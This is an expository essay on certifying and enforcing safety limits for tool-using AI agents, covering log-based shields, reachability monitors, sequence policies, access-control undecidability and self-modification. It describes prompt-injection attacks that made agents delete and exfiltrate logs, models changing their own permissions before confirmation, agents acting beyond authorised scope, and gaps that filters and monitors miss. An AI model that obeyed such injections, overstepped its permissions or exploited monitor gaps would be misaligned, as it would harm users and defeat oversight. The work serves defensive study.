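An AI system's legal duties can even depend on when it was first sold. Under the amended Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market before the Act's high-risk duties begin for them are exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. Suppose two companies sell identical hiring tools to private employers, and one sold its first copy on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. Only the second has to comply, so the system's state must include the date the first copy reached the market and whether the design has changed significantly since. "Significantly" is another word with no exact threshold. A major update to an exempt tool also changes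 which law applies, so the company has to be ready to meet the full set of duties before it releases the update.

A guarantee about the future therefore needs an assumption about the legislature, which in the model belongs to the environment. If any rule could change overnight, hardly any state would be viable. A designer might assume a minimum notice period and require that the system can always adapt within it. The bans gave providers a little over four months from publication. The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in its *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025). Another firm, Freshfields, expects the package that covers data to be agreed in the first half of 2027. An agent that handles erasure requests with a fixed copy of today's rules could go on following them correctly after they are no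 longer the law.

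## A language-model agent that calls tools: certifying a bound from logs

The erasure agent's chance of missing its deadline followed from an assumed failure rate of 0.1 per attempt. For an agent already in use, such rates can be estimated from logs that record each action and what happened next. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs to bound the probability that an agent built on a large language model does irreversible harm during a task. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to ordinary software to read a file, send an email or make a payment. The language model chooses each call after seeing the results of earlier ones.

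Engineers can't analyse a language model the way they analyse a car's brakes, and the model's owner may replace it within months. Baheri and Wei therefore place a safety filter, called a shield, between the model and its tools, and prove a bound that holds for any model behind it. Alshiekh and colleagues had already used shields in reinforcement learning in 2018, computing each one from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment. Baheri and Wei don't know the environment's probabilities, so they estimate them.

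### From a transcript to a finite state

All the information a language model has about its task is in the transcript, the record of every prompt, call and reply so far. The number of possible transcripts is unlimited, so Baheri and Wei summarise each one by a few predicates, statements that are either true or false. In their file-system example, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has received confirmation for a change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. These four predicates have at most 16 combinations of values.

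The possible actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. If an argument affects safety, such as the directory a deletion applies to, either the call type or the state has to include it.

The method makes four assumptions about this small model. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the call, although the language model may use the whole transcript to choose the call. Harm is irreversible, so an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there. HALT always leads to a safe stop from any state in which no harm has occurred. Finally, the environment responds in the same way to every controller. A file system deletes a file in the same way whichever model makes the call, but a website that shows different pages to different agents would violate this assumption.

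The filter has a list of permitted calls for each state, and HALT is on every list. If the language model proposes a forbidden call, the filter blocks it and prompts the model for another. In the experiments, a fourth blocked call in a row ended the task with HALT.

### Bounding probabilities that nobody knows

For each pair of a state and a call, the logs show how often each next state followed. Because these frequencies contain sampling error, Baheri and Wei surround them with a confidence set, which holds every probability distribution within a distance β of the observed one. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With n recorded outcomes and m possible next states,

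β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · J/δ)).

J is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one true distribution lies outside its set.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs, δ is 0.05, and a call has two possible outcomes and 4,000 records. Then β is 0.064. Raising the probability of one outcome lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the true probability of harm may exceed the observed frequency by β/2, or 0.032. A call that did no harm in 4,000 attempts could still do harm 3.2% of the time. Four times as many records would halve this figure.

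The formula requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Logs from a working agent violate this if, for instance, the agent stops using a tool after its first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the sample size n before looking at any data and use only the first n outcomes for each pair. If a pair has fewer than n records, they allow every distribution over its possible next states.

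An engineer also has to list the possible next states for each call, and the list must contain all of Post(s, a). Extra entries only loosen the bound, but a missing entry can make it false.

The calculation then works backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest risk of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, 0 after a safe stop, and 0 in all other states when k = 0. Otherwise,

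Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a and over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set and the sum runs over the next states s′. The formula combines the most dangerous permitted call with the most dangerous distribution that the logs don't rule out. To find that distribution, the program moves up to β/2 of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

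If the call with 4,000 clean records leaves the state unchanged whenever it does no harm, an agent could make it ten times, which raises the bound to 1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰, or about 28%. A filter that allows at most 5% risk would have to limit or forbid this call, even though the logs contain no accident.

The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every controller that obeys the filter has probability at most V_T(s₀) of doing harm within T calls from the starting state s₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true distribution lies in its confidence set. The proof assumes this and uses induction on the number of calls left. With no calls left, the bound is exact. With k calls left, a controller's risk is an average of the risks with k − 1 calls left, taken over the calls it might choose and their outcomes. This average can't exceed Vₖ(s), because Vₖ(s) is a maximum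 over all permitted calls and over a confidence set that includes the true distribution. Remembering the whole transcript doesn't help a hostile controller, since the outcome probabilities depend only on the state and the call.

The owner can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate, as long as the environment, tools, predicates, permissions and definition of harm stay the same. Some agents could break this condition by changing their own permissions.

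The theorem's risk budget applies to each task, so a budget of 5% allows an average of up to 50 harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks. The probability δ applies only once, to the logs. If the logs happen to be misleading, the certificate may be wrong for every task.

The program that builds the filter starts by permitting every call, then forbids one call in one state at a time until V_T(s₀) is within the budget. It gives priority to removals that lower the risk a lot and that block calls a competent agent would rarely need. If it only minimized the number of removals, it would tend to confine the agent to its starting state, which takes few removals but makes the agent useless. The same logs can be used to choose the filter and to certify it, because the confidence sets don't depend on the choice of filter.

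### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a problem whose true risk they could calculate. An agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid from one corner to the opposite corner in at most 16 moves. The middle 3 × 3 block is unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst possible controller ends up in the block almost every time.

With 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 0.10, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the certificate is correct but eight times the true value. A simulated adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The method's caution also made the filter more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used every logged outcome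 instead of the first n. For the same filter, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged runs to 0.023 with 120,000.

A guarantee with 95% confidence may fail for one set of logs in 20. Baheri and Wei generated 100 new datasets of 2,500 runs and 100 of 12,000 runs, and built a filter from each. For all 200 filters, the true worst-case risk was within both the certificate and the budget.

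In the file-system test, the agent has to get confirmation and then change a file in a production directory. It can do harm by giving itself access to that directory before it has confirmation and then writing or deleting there. It can also do harm by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did either. The table compares five filters built from these logs, with results averaged over 200 repetitions. With each filter in place, a competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs.

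| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0.00 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0.00 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets (Baheri and Wei) | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

The filter that used the estimated probabilities directly gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and permitted everything. The count threshold was safe but forbade 80.2% of pairs, because it treated every rare call as dangerous. The method with confidence sets forbade about four of the 96 pairs. It also treated rare calls as unknown, but forbade them only if one of their listed outcomes could lead to harm.

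So the protection against unseen hazards came from the engineer's list of possible outcomes, which the logs could not have supplied. The certified risk of 0.00 also suggests that, once the filter removed those few pairs, no listed sequence of outcomes led to harm. If one had, the sampling error would probably have made the certified risk visibly above zero. The file-system test therefore resembles computing a viability kernel, and the grid is the better test of the probabilities.

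### Seven controllers behind one filter

The next experiment kept the filter for the file system and changed the controller. Baheri and Wei used the scripted agent and three open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its choices are, so there were seven controllers with 150 runs each. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file contained a prompt injection, a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

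Without the filter, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%. With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm, so at 95% confidence each controller's rate of harm is at most 2% and the average over all seven is at most 0.29%. The table shows the five controllers for which Baheri and Wei give full results.

| Controller | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter | Blocked per 100 executed calls |
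|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

At temperature 0, the largest model did harm only when attacked, and the attack worked in 31 of 39 runs. The filter stopped these attacks by blocking 39 deletions, and the model's success rate stayed the same. The middle model became more successful with the filter. It tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation, but when the filter blocked the change and prompted the model again, it obtained the confirmation. A filter that halted at the first forbidden call would have ended those runs. The smallest model always began with the same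 forbidden call and never finished the task.

The models are small, but the theorem doesn't depend on how capable the controller is. Under the certificate, the rate should be zero as long as the file system behaves as the predicates describe, and Baheri and Wei built both the file system and the predicates. The experiment is better evidence about the filter's downsides than about how often such agents would do harm in a real company.

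### When stopping is a breach

This method relies heavily on the assumption that the agent can halt safely. A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so at least one filter meets any budget. Every harmless state is also viable, because the agent can halt there, so the set of harmless states is its own viability kernel. An agent that has done no harm after T calls can halt and will do none later, so the limit of T calls is not a problem. The method still has to calculate how much the agent may do besides halting.

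This changes when stopping breaks a rule, as it did for the agent with five credits when it had no log. Likewise, an erasure agent that hands an unfinished request to a person doesn't stop the legal clock. In such states HALT may lead straight to a breach, and there may be no filter that meets the budget. One first has to find the lowest risk that any filter can achieve:

Wₖ(s) = min over a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) Wₖ₋₁(s′).

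A filter that meets a budget ε exists exactly when W_T(s₀) ≤ ε, provided the filter may use the number of remaining calls. T must also be large enough for the agent to reach a lawful stop. Otherwise, like the collision check that covered only the next tenth of a second, the calculation can certify a state that leads inevitably to a breach after more than T calls.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, start from the problem that refusing to act can itself cause harm. If a language model is driving a fast car towards an obstacle and refuses to steer to either side, the car will hit the obstacle. In another example, a shopping agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget before an automatic checkout and can remove at most five items. If the agent does nothing, it will overspend.

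The cart can also reach dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer meet the $50 budget. With k removals left, the agent can meet the budget if and only if the cart's total without its k most expensive items is at most $50. Suppose the cart holds items costing $25, $20, $20, $15 and $10, and the agent can remove two. Removing the $25 item and a $20 item leaves $45. But if the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55.

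Pandya and colleagues train a monitor and a fallback policy together. The monitor estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on, the quantity that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes. They define this quantity on the model's latent state, its internal representation of what it has read, because the agent never observes the world directly. The latent states from which the agent can avoid failure forever form the "maximal latent safe set", a viability kernel in the model's latent space. When the monitor predicts that a proposed action will lead out of this set, the fallback policy replaces it.

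They tested this in a simulation where a language model steers a vehicle past obstacles using text descriptions. A fine-tuned model with one billion parameters reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the true state failed in 13.2%, while GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job without training, failed in 68.2%. A filter that stopped when it detected danger had a lower failure rate than the trained system, but only because the simulation ended then. Giving that filter a good recovery policy didn't help much, because its monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash and so often raised the alarm too late to recover.

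Baheri and Wei's proved bound applies to agents that can always stop. Pandya and colleagues' method can also handle agents that can't, but it has no proved bound, only measured failure rates. When a proposed action led to a state from which the fallback policy would fail, their monitor detected this only 56% of the time. Training the monitor also requires a simulator that reliably reports whether each run ended safely.

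### Rules for single calls and for sequences

Other filters enforce written rules without estimating probabilities. Many judge each call separately, and *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central weakness of present safeguards. It gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network and several times takes a little from the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together the changes prevent the network from restoring emergency service within the required time.

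*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* defines admissible actions in a way that can leave an agent with none. For example, once an agent has spent a certain share of its budget without producing a usable result, the runtime permits only actions that produce one, such as saving a draft. If saving a draft requires a person's approval and nobody is available to give it, the agent has no admissible action. The paper also formulates the choice of actions as an optimisation problem in which the agent takes exactly one action at each step, so that problem has no solution when no action is admissible.

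The paper does look ahead where money is concerned. An agent may take an action that produces no usable result only if

money spent + cost of the action + reserve ≤ budget,

where the reserve is enough to produce a usable result from the next state. In the example with five credits, a reserve of two credits would stop the agent from running once it has two left, exactly as the viability kernel requires. The proof assumes that cost estimates are never too low and that an affordable action to save the result remains available. It guarantees that the agent can try to save its work, but not that it will succeed. There is no similar reserve for approvals or for time.

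Some rules can only be stated for a sequence of calls. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate language model writes a policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email or web page can't normally influence the policy. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then permit a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there. A program tracks the agent's progress through the permitted sequence and stores the results that later rules refer to. The relevant part of the history becomes part of the state, as it did for traffic rules with a time limit.

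Sapien guarantees that no call outside the policy runs, even if an attacker controls the agent completely, as long as the agent can't bypass the filter. How much this protects the user depends on the policy. Tiffany and colleagues examined whether a hijacked agent could achieve an attacker's goal using only permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the language model. On the longer tasks of the Toolathlon benchmark, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of permitted tools. Most of the remaining attacks depended on what a text meant. For instance, a policy may let the agent write a summary but can't reliably check whether the summary is true.

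Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien provides safety but not liveness. It permits a call if the calls so far could be the beginning of a permitted sequence, so an agent may stop partway through the sequence. If a company must notify customers after charging them, an agent could charge a customer and stop without violating the policy. Rules like this need a deadline and a viability calculation.

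The policies can also leave an agent stuck. On AgentDojo, the agents found a permitted call after only 17 of 54 blocked ones, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. But on Toolathlon, they overcame 84% of the blocks within one further attempt. An agent that gets stuck fails its task, but it breaks no rule if the rules allow it to stop.

### Errors in the predicates

A certificate applies to the real agent only if the predicates capture everything that affects the next state. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and call are known. In the file-system example, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 state-action pairs with enough data. When they removed the predicate that records confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7 pairs. Without that predicate, agents with and without confirmation appear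 to be in the same state, although the same write is authorised for one and harmful for the other.

The test can show that a set of predicates is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. It covers only calls that appear in the logs and looks back only one step. Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small error adds to the certified risk. If the true distributions for transcripts with the same predicates differ by at most η, a wider confidence set restores the guarantee and adds at most Tη/2 to that risk.

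This margin grows quickly. Over ten calls, keeping the extra risk below 0.05 requires η below 0.01. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file system was 0.08, which would add up to 0.4 to the risk. Random variation alone could have produced a difference that large, so it isn't evidence of a real dependence. But the data are too few to show that η is small enough for a useful certificate.

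The predicates may also be uncertain, for example if a classifier decides whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message refers to a confidential matter and 0.25 that the second does. A filter that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message would let both through. The probability that at least one refers to a confidential matter is 0.59 if the two events are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

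Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation, and block the call if the bound is too high. An exact calculation would grow exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster approximation that never underestimates the risk. Their method accounts for everything the agent has done but checks only the next call, so it could still permit a call that leads to a dead end. It also assumes that attackers can't make the classifier fail more often than it did in testing, which is a strong assumption when they can choose the text the classifier reads.

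*A Policy Algebra* separates this problem from errors in the filter. The probability of permitting an unsafe action is at most the probability that the filter receives wrong facts plus the probability that it errs when the facts are right. The paper's theorems concern only the second probability. Similarly, Baheri and Wei's certificate bounds only the harm that their predicates record.

A missing transition is more serious than an inaccurate probability, because collecting more logs doesn't correct the list of possible outcomes. Tiffany and colleagues list some incidents from 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope. A guarantee would be void if the model behind it left out a transition like these.

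### Between the check and the action

Other programs can also cause a transition that the model leaves out. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to write to a shared file. A filter checks that the file is unlocked and approves the call. Another agent then locks the file, and the approved call writes to it anyway. The paper proves that any system that checks and acts in separate steps can fail this way if other processes can make an approved action inadmissible between the steps.

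A more detailed policy doesn't help, because the filter's decision was correct for the state it checked. Checking again just before the action only shortens the gap between check and action. To remove the gap, the system must make the two one indivisible step, for example by holding a lock on the account during both or by putting them in one database transaction. The paper finds that common access-control tools, including Open Policy Agent and Amazon's IAM, check and act separately. Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, combines the steps for a single object but not for limits that several objects share.

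A probabilistic certificate can tolerate some interference. If another charge empties the account between the check and the payment in 1% of cases, that outcome will appear in about 1% of the logged cases, and the confidence set will account for it. This works only if the engineer has listed that outcome as possible and the interference doesn't become more frequent. A slow filter could make interference more frequent by lengthening the time between the check and the payment. In Sapien, the checks that use a language model added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per task on AgentDojo. Logs from an agent without a filter would not reflect this delay.

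Asking a person for approval doesn't remove the gap either. The balance may fall while the request waits for a manager, so the system has to check the balance again in the same step that makes the payment.

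## An agent that can change its own permissions or code: when closure cannot be decided

Baheri and Wei's certificate lapses when an agent gains a tool or a permission, because the change adds transitions that the certificate doesn't cover. Many agents can make such changes themselves by starting sub-agents, passing credentials to them, installing software or editing their own code. To keep such an agent in B, someone has to work out both what it can do now and what it could become able to do.

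### The access matrix

Researchers first studied this problem in computers shared by several people. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses an access matrix to record who may do what. The matrix has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

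The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a sequence of simple operations. The six simple operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In one example, Sam creates two files, which makes him their owner, and then lets Joe execute one and read the other.

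| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

Before Sam shares Data, he may want to know whether Joe could pass on the right to read it. In this system Joe can't, because only an owner can give out rights and no command transfers ownership. If another command let readers add other readers, Joe could share the file with anyone.

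The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can enter a right r in a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues call such an entry a leak. All sharing requires leaks, so some are harmless. Sam would therefore first remove himself, and anyone else he trusts not to give the right away, from the matrix.

To put the same question in terms of an allowed set, let B contain every matrix in which r appears only in cells that had it at the start. The starting matrix is safe if no sequence of commands leads from it out of B. The matrices reachable from a safe start form a closed set inside B, even if B itself is not closed.

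This version differs slightly from the original definition. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that "before" can mean either at the start or just before the operation. Harrison and colleagues' formal definition uses the second meaning, so losing r and then regaining it counts as a leak, even if the matrix ends up as it began. Tripunitara and Li's "simple safety" is the question of whether the system can reach a matrix in which someone has a right they lacked at the start, which is equivalent to whether it can leave B. Both versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every system and every starting matrix.

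### Why no algorithm can answer every case

The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer. It represents the computer as a Turing machine, a simple model that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, while switching between a finite number of internal states. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state (a version of the halting problem).

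Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the cells. If the second cell holds the symbol X, the second subject has a right called X over itself. If the machine is reading that cell in state q, the subject also has a right called q over itself.

Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands. Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads X, it writes Y, switches to state p and moves one cell left. The matching command takes two subjects and checks that the first owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives the first subject the right p over itself. When the machine moves onto unused tape, the command creates a new subject.

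At most one command can run at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right named after the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always decided the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also show that the question is undecidable even for some fixed lists of commands, because one universal machine can run any program written on its tape.

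A program that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually detect an unsafe system, but it may run forever on a safe one. The deletion procedure for the viability kernel doesn't solve this problem, because it needs a finite set of states.

### Restrictions that make safety decidable

If no command can create a subject or an object, the number of possible matrices is finite and the search ends, but it can take far too long. Ten subjects, ten files and three kinds of right allow 2⁶⁰⁰ matrices, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Harrison and colleagues prove that this version of the question is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that it takes exponential time in the worst case. The question is therefore decidable on a real computer, because its memory is limited, but it can still be hard to answer.

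The question remains undecidable even when deletion is banned and rights can only accumulate, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command that creates a subject then can't also give it rights, so every new subject starts with none. Commands can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent, so a leak that uses several new subjects would work just as well with one. This limits the number of commands needed before a leak to g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1, for g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects. For four kinds of right and a matrix the size of Sam and Joe's, the limit is 61.

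Tripunitara and Li found that this argument wrongly omits deletions, which matter when a subject loses a right and regains it. They give a corrected proof with a larger limit, and note that the original argument is valid for simple safety. The restriction is severe, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues concede that systems restricted in this way are not very realistic.

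The take-grant model allows unlimited creation but has only four fixed rules. It represents rights as labelled arrows in a graph of subjects and objects. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) shows how to decide safety in this model in time proportional to the size of the graph.

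The answer can be surprising even in a small system. Suppose a planning agent can read the payroll file and has the take right over a worker agent. The planner can acquire the worker's rights, but no single rule lets the worker acquire the planner's. The worker can still get access to the payroll in four steps if the planner cooperates:

1. The worker creates a mailbox over which it has both take and grant rights.
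2. The planner takes the grant right over the mailbox from the worker.
3. The planner grants the mailbox the right to read the payroll.
4. The worker takes that right from the mailbox.

If every node in the graph is a subject, a right can spread from its holder to any subject connected to the holder by a chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. To test whether a right can spread to a given subject, an algorithm only has to look for such a chain. Passive objects such as files complicate the test, but it still runs in linear time.

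But the model can't express many ordinary policies, such as a rule that passing on a right requires a manager's approval. It also assumes that all subjects cooperate, so it may class a system as unsafe because of a conspiracy that would never happen. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can find security flaws in existing systems with the right extensions. Naftaly Minsky and Ravi Sandhu later developed models between the two extremes to find out what makes safety undecidable, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts.

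### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about programs in 1953. If a property depends on what a program does rather than on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents, where the property is that a program's effects comply with a policy.

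For example, suppose the policy forbids emailing customer data. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P without letting it affect the outside world, then emails the data if P halts. The new program breaks the policy exactly when P halts. A checker that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

McCann, who works at the company Mashin, argues that checking behaviour in this way leaves gaps between what an agent can do and what its rules cover. In one example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent puts such data from a database into a web address and opens the address with its browsing tool, which the filter doesn't cover.

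McCann's remedy is to separate computing from acting. Programs may compute anything, but they can affect the world only by issuing structured requests, which a single component checks and carries out. This component can always decide whether a request has the required permission, because it examines the request and not the program that produced it.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally". It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program complies, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that contains no instruction to contact the outside world is easy to prove compliant. McCann accepts that compliance may be decidable for programs in a restricted language.

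A checker can also be conservative, accepting only programs that it can prove compliant. It then never accepts a noncompliant program, but it rejects some compliant ones. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the design of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it allows a sentence with two readings, but a standard test can prove that the grammars of most programming languages do not. The researchers had found no equally useful test for protection systems.

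A filter can keep the system in B forever by checking one command at a time. It is easy to tell whether a command, run on the current matrix, would enter r in a new cell, and the filter refuses every command that would. This works even if no algorithm can decide whether the unfiltered commands could lead out of B. With the filter, B is controlled invariant, because refusing a command breaks no rule. If someone had to receive r by a deadline, refusal could itself be a breach, and the filter would need to look further ahead.

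McCann also says that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. But a monitor that can block actions doesn't have to predict them, because it can check each one when the program proposes it, as the component in McCann's design does.

That design still depends on the policy. In the browsing example, a policy that checks only whether the agent may open web pages would let the data out. The policy would have to detect the data in the address, or forbid browsing once the agent has read sensitive records. McCann acknowledges that the design enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one, and that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to use it.

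A limit on how long an agent runs makes its behaviour decidable in principle, but the number of possible runs is usually too large to check. An agent that makes 20 calls, choosing each time from ten tools with 100 possible arguments each, has 10⁶⁰ possible runs. Engineers therefore often check a much smaller model of the agent.

### A model with 273 states

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* takes this approach with an agent runtime called Antahkarana. Its checker starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible transition and tests five invariants in each of the 273 states it reaches. Two cover the tokens that authorise tool calls and the agent's authority to write. The other three require the agent to stay within its budget, to delete everything derived from a fact when it forgets that fact, and to honour its obligations even when they conflict. The search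 continues until it finds no new states, so it amounts to a complete proof for this model.

As with the model of the agent, the paper tests the checker on deliberately broken versions of a separate model, this one a 291-state model of the runtime's core. The shortest failures in the three broken versions were four steps for an action that bypassed the permission check, five for reuse of a single-use token, and eight for an action after the supervisor had stopped the agent. These tests show that the checker can detect such faults, but not that the chosen invariants cover every kind of harm.

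The runtime also lets the system propose changes to its own policy. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically once it passes a series of tests, while one that loosens the policy needs a person's approval. Proposals can only alter policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories, so the system cannot propose changes to those tests. In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59.

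Automatic tightening is safe when every requirement is a prohibition, since blocking an action can't create a new way out of B. It can be unsafe when the system also has duties, because the blocked action may be the only way to fulfil one. For example, if the agent with five credits blocked its own ability to save a log, it would have no viable running state left. A system with duties should therefore check that even a stricter policy leaves its current state in the viability kernel.

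The running system could differ from the model. The model leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the runtime may issue a valid token for that action, and every invariant will still hold. The model is also small, so it could miss a fault that appears only with more agents or longer runs.

The code may also not match the model. To detect mismatches, the paper replays execution records through its model of the runtime's core. The model accepted a million legal records and rejected one record containing a bypass. But the million records were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about real use, and the monitors in the live system check only a sample of events. The paper acknowledges that all its results come from its own test suite.

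### Gaining a tool as a boundary event

Suppose an agent installs a connector to a payment service and stores a credential for deploying software, but uses neither. A record of its outside effects would be empty. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) still classes the installation as a boundary event and requires a decision and a permanent record before it takes effect, just as it would for a payment.

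They call such events "second-order" because they change what the system can do later. One type is a change in tools, privileges, or the number of running agents and the connections between them. The other is a policy change that adds to the sequences of outside actions the system could take within the next H steps.

If the agent can't install a connector without approval, the set of states with no connector and no unauthorised payment is closed until someone approves one. Until then, safety doesn't depend on the agent's choices. Once the connector is installed, safety depends on the agent or a filter refusing every unauthorised payment. Reviewing only payments would miss the loss of the stronger guarantee.

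If the connector only gives the agent more options, the viability kernel doesn't shrink, because the agent can stay safe by not using them. The kernel may shrink if the connector also gives the environment new moves, for example if an outsider could steal the credential or the service could charge a fee that overdraws the account.

Romanchuk and Bondar count any change in the set of tools, even a harmless replacement, because they would rather review too much than miss an expansion. This takes up reviewers' time, so they also relate how fast a system expands to how much its reviewers can handle. Their test for policy changes misses a new permission that becomes usable only after H steps, just as a collision check with a short horizon misses later collisions. They don't claim that the exact set of possible sequences is computable in general.

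### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that rewrites its own code is, in effect, building a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

In a simple version of the problem, an agent A₀ reasons in a formal theory T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the system will then stay in B. This makes it a conservative checker, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. It now considers replacing itself with A₁, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory but thinks faster. A₀ can't predict everything A₁ will do, so it needs a general argument that A₁ is safe:

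1. From A₁'s code, A₀ can prove that A₁ will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve A₁, A₀ must prove that the action will actually be safe.
3. A₀ therefore needs T to prove, for every action A₁ might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P.
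5. So T can supply what A₀ needs only for actions that it already proves safe. If T could supply it for every statement, including 0 = 1, T would prove 0 = 1 and be worthless.

A₀ therefore has to reject A₁, and would reject even an exact copy of itself.

To prove Löb's theorem, write □P for "T proves P" and suppose that T proves □P → P. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. Now reason inside T and assume □S. Then T proves □S → P. T also proves □S, because T can verify its own proofs, so T proves P. That is □P, and P follows by the supposition. T therefore proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T can verify that proof too, so it proves □S, and therefore P.

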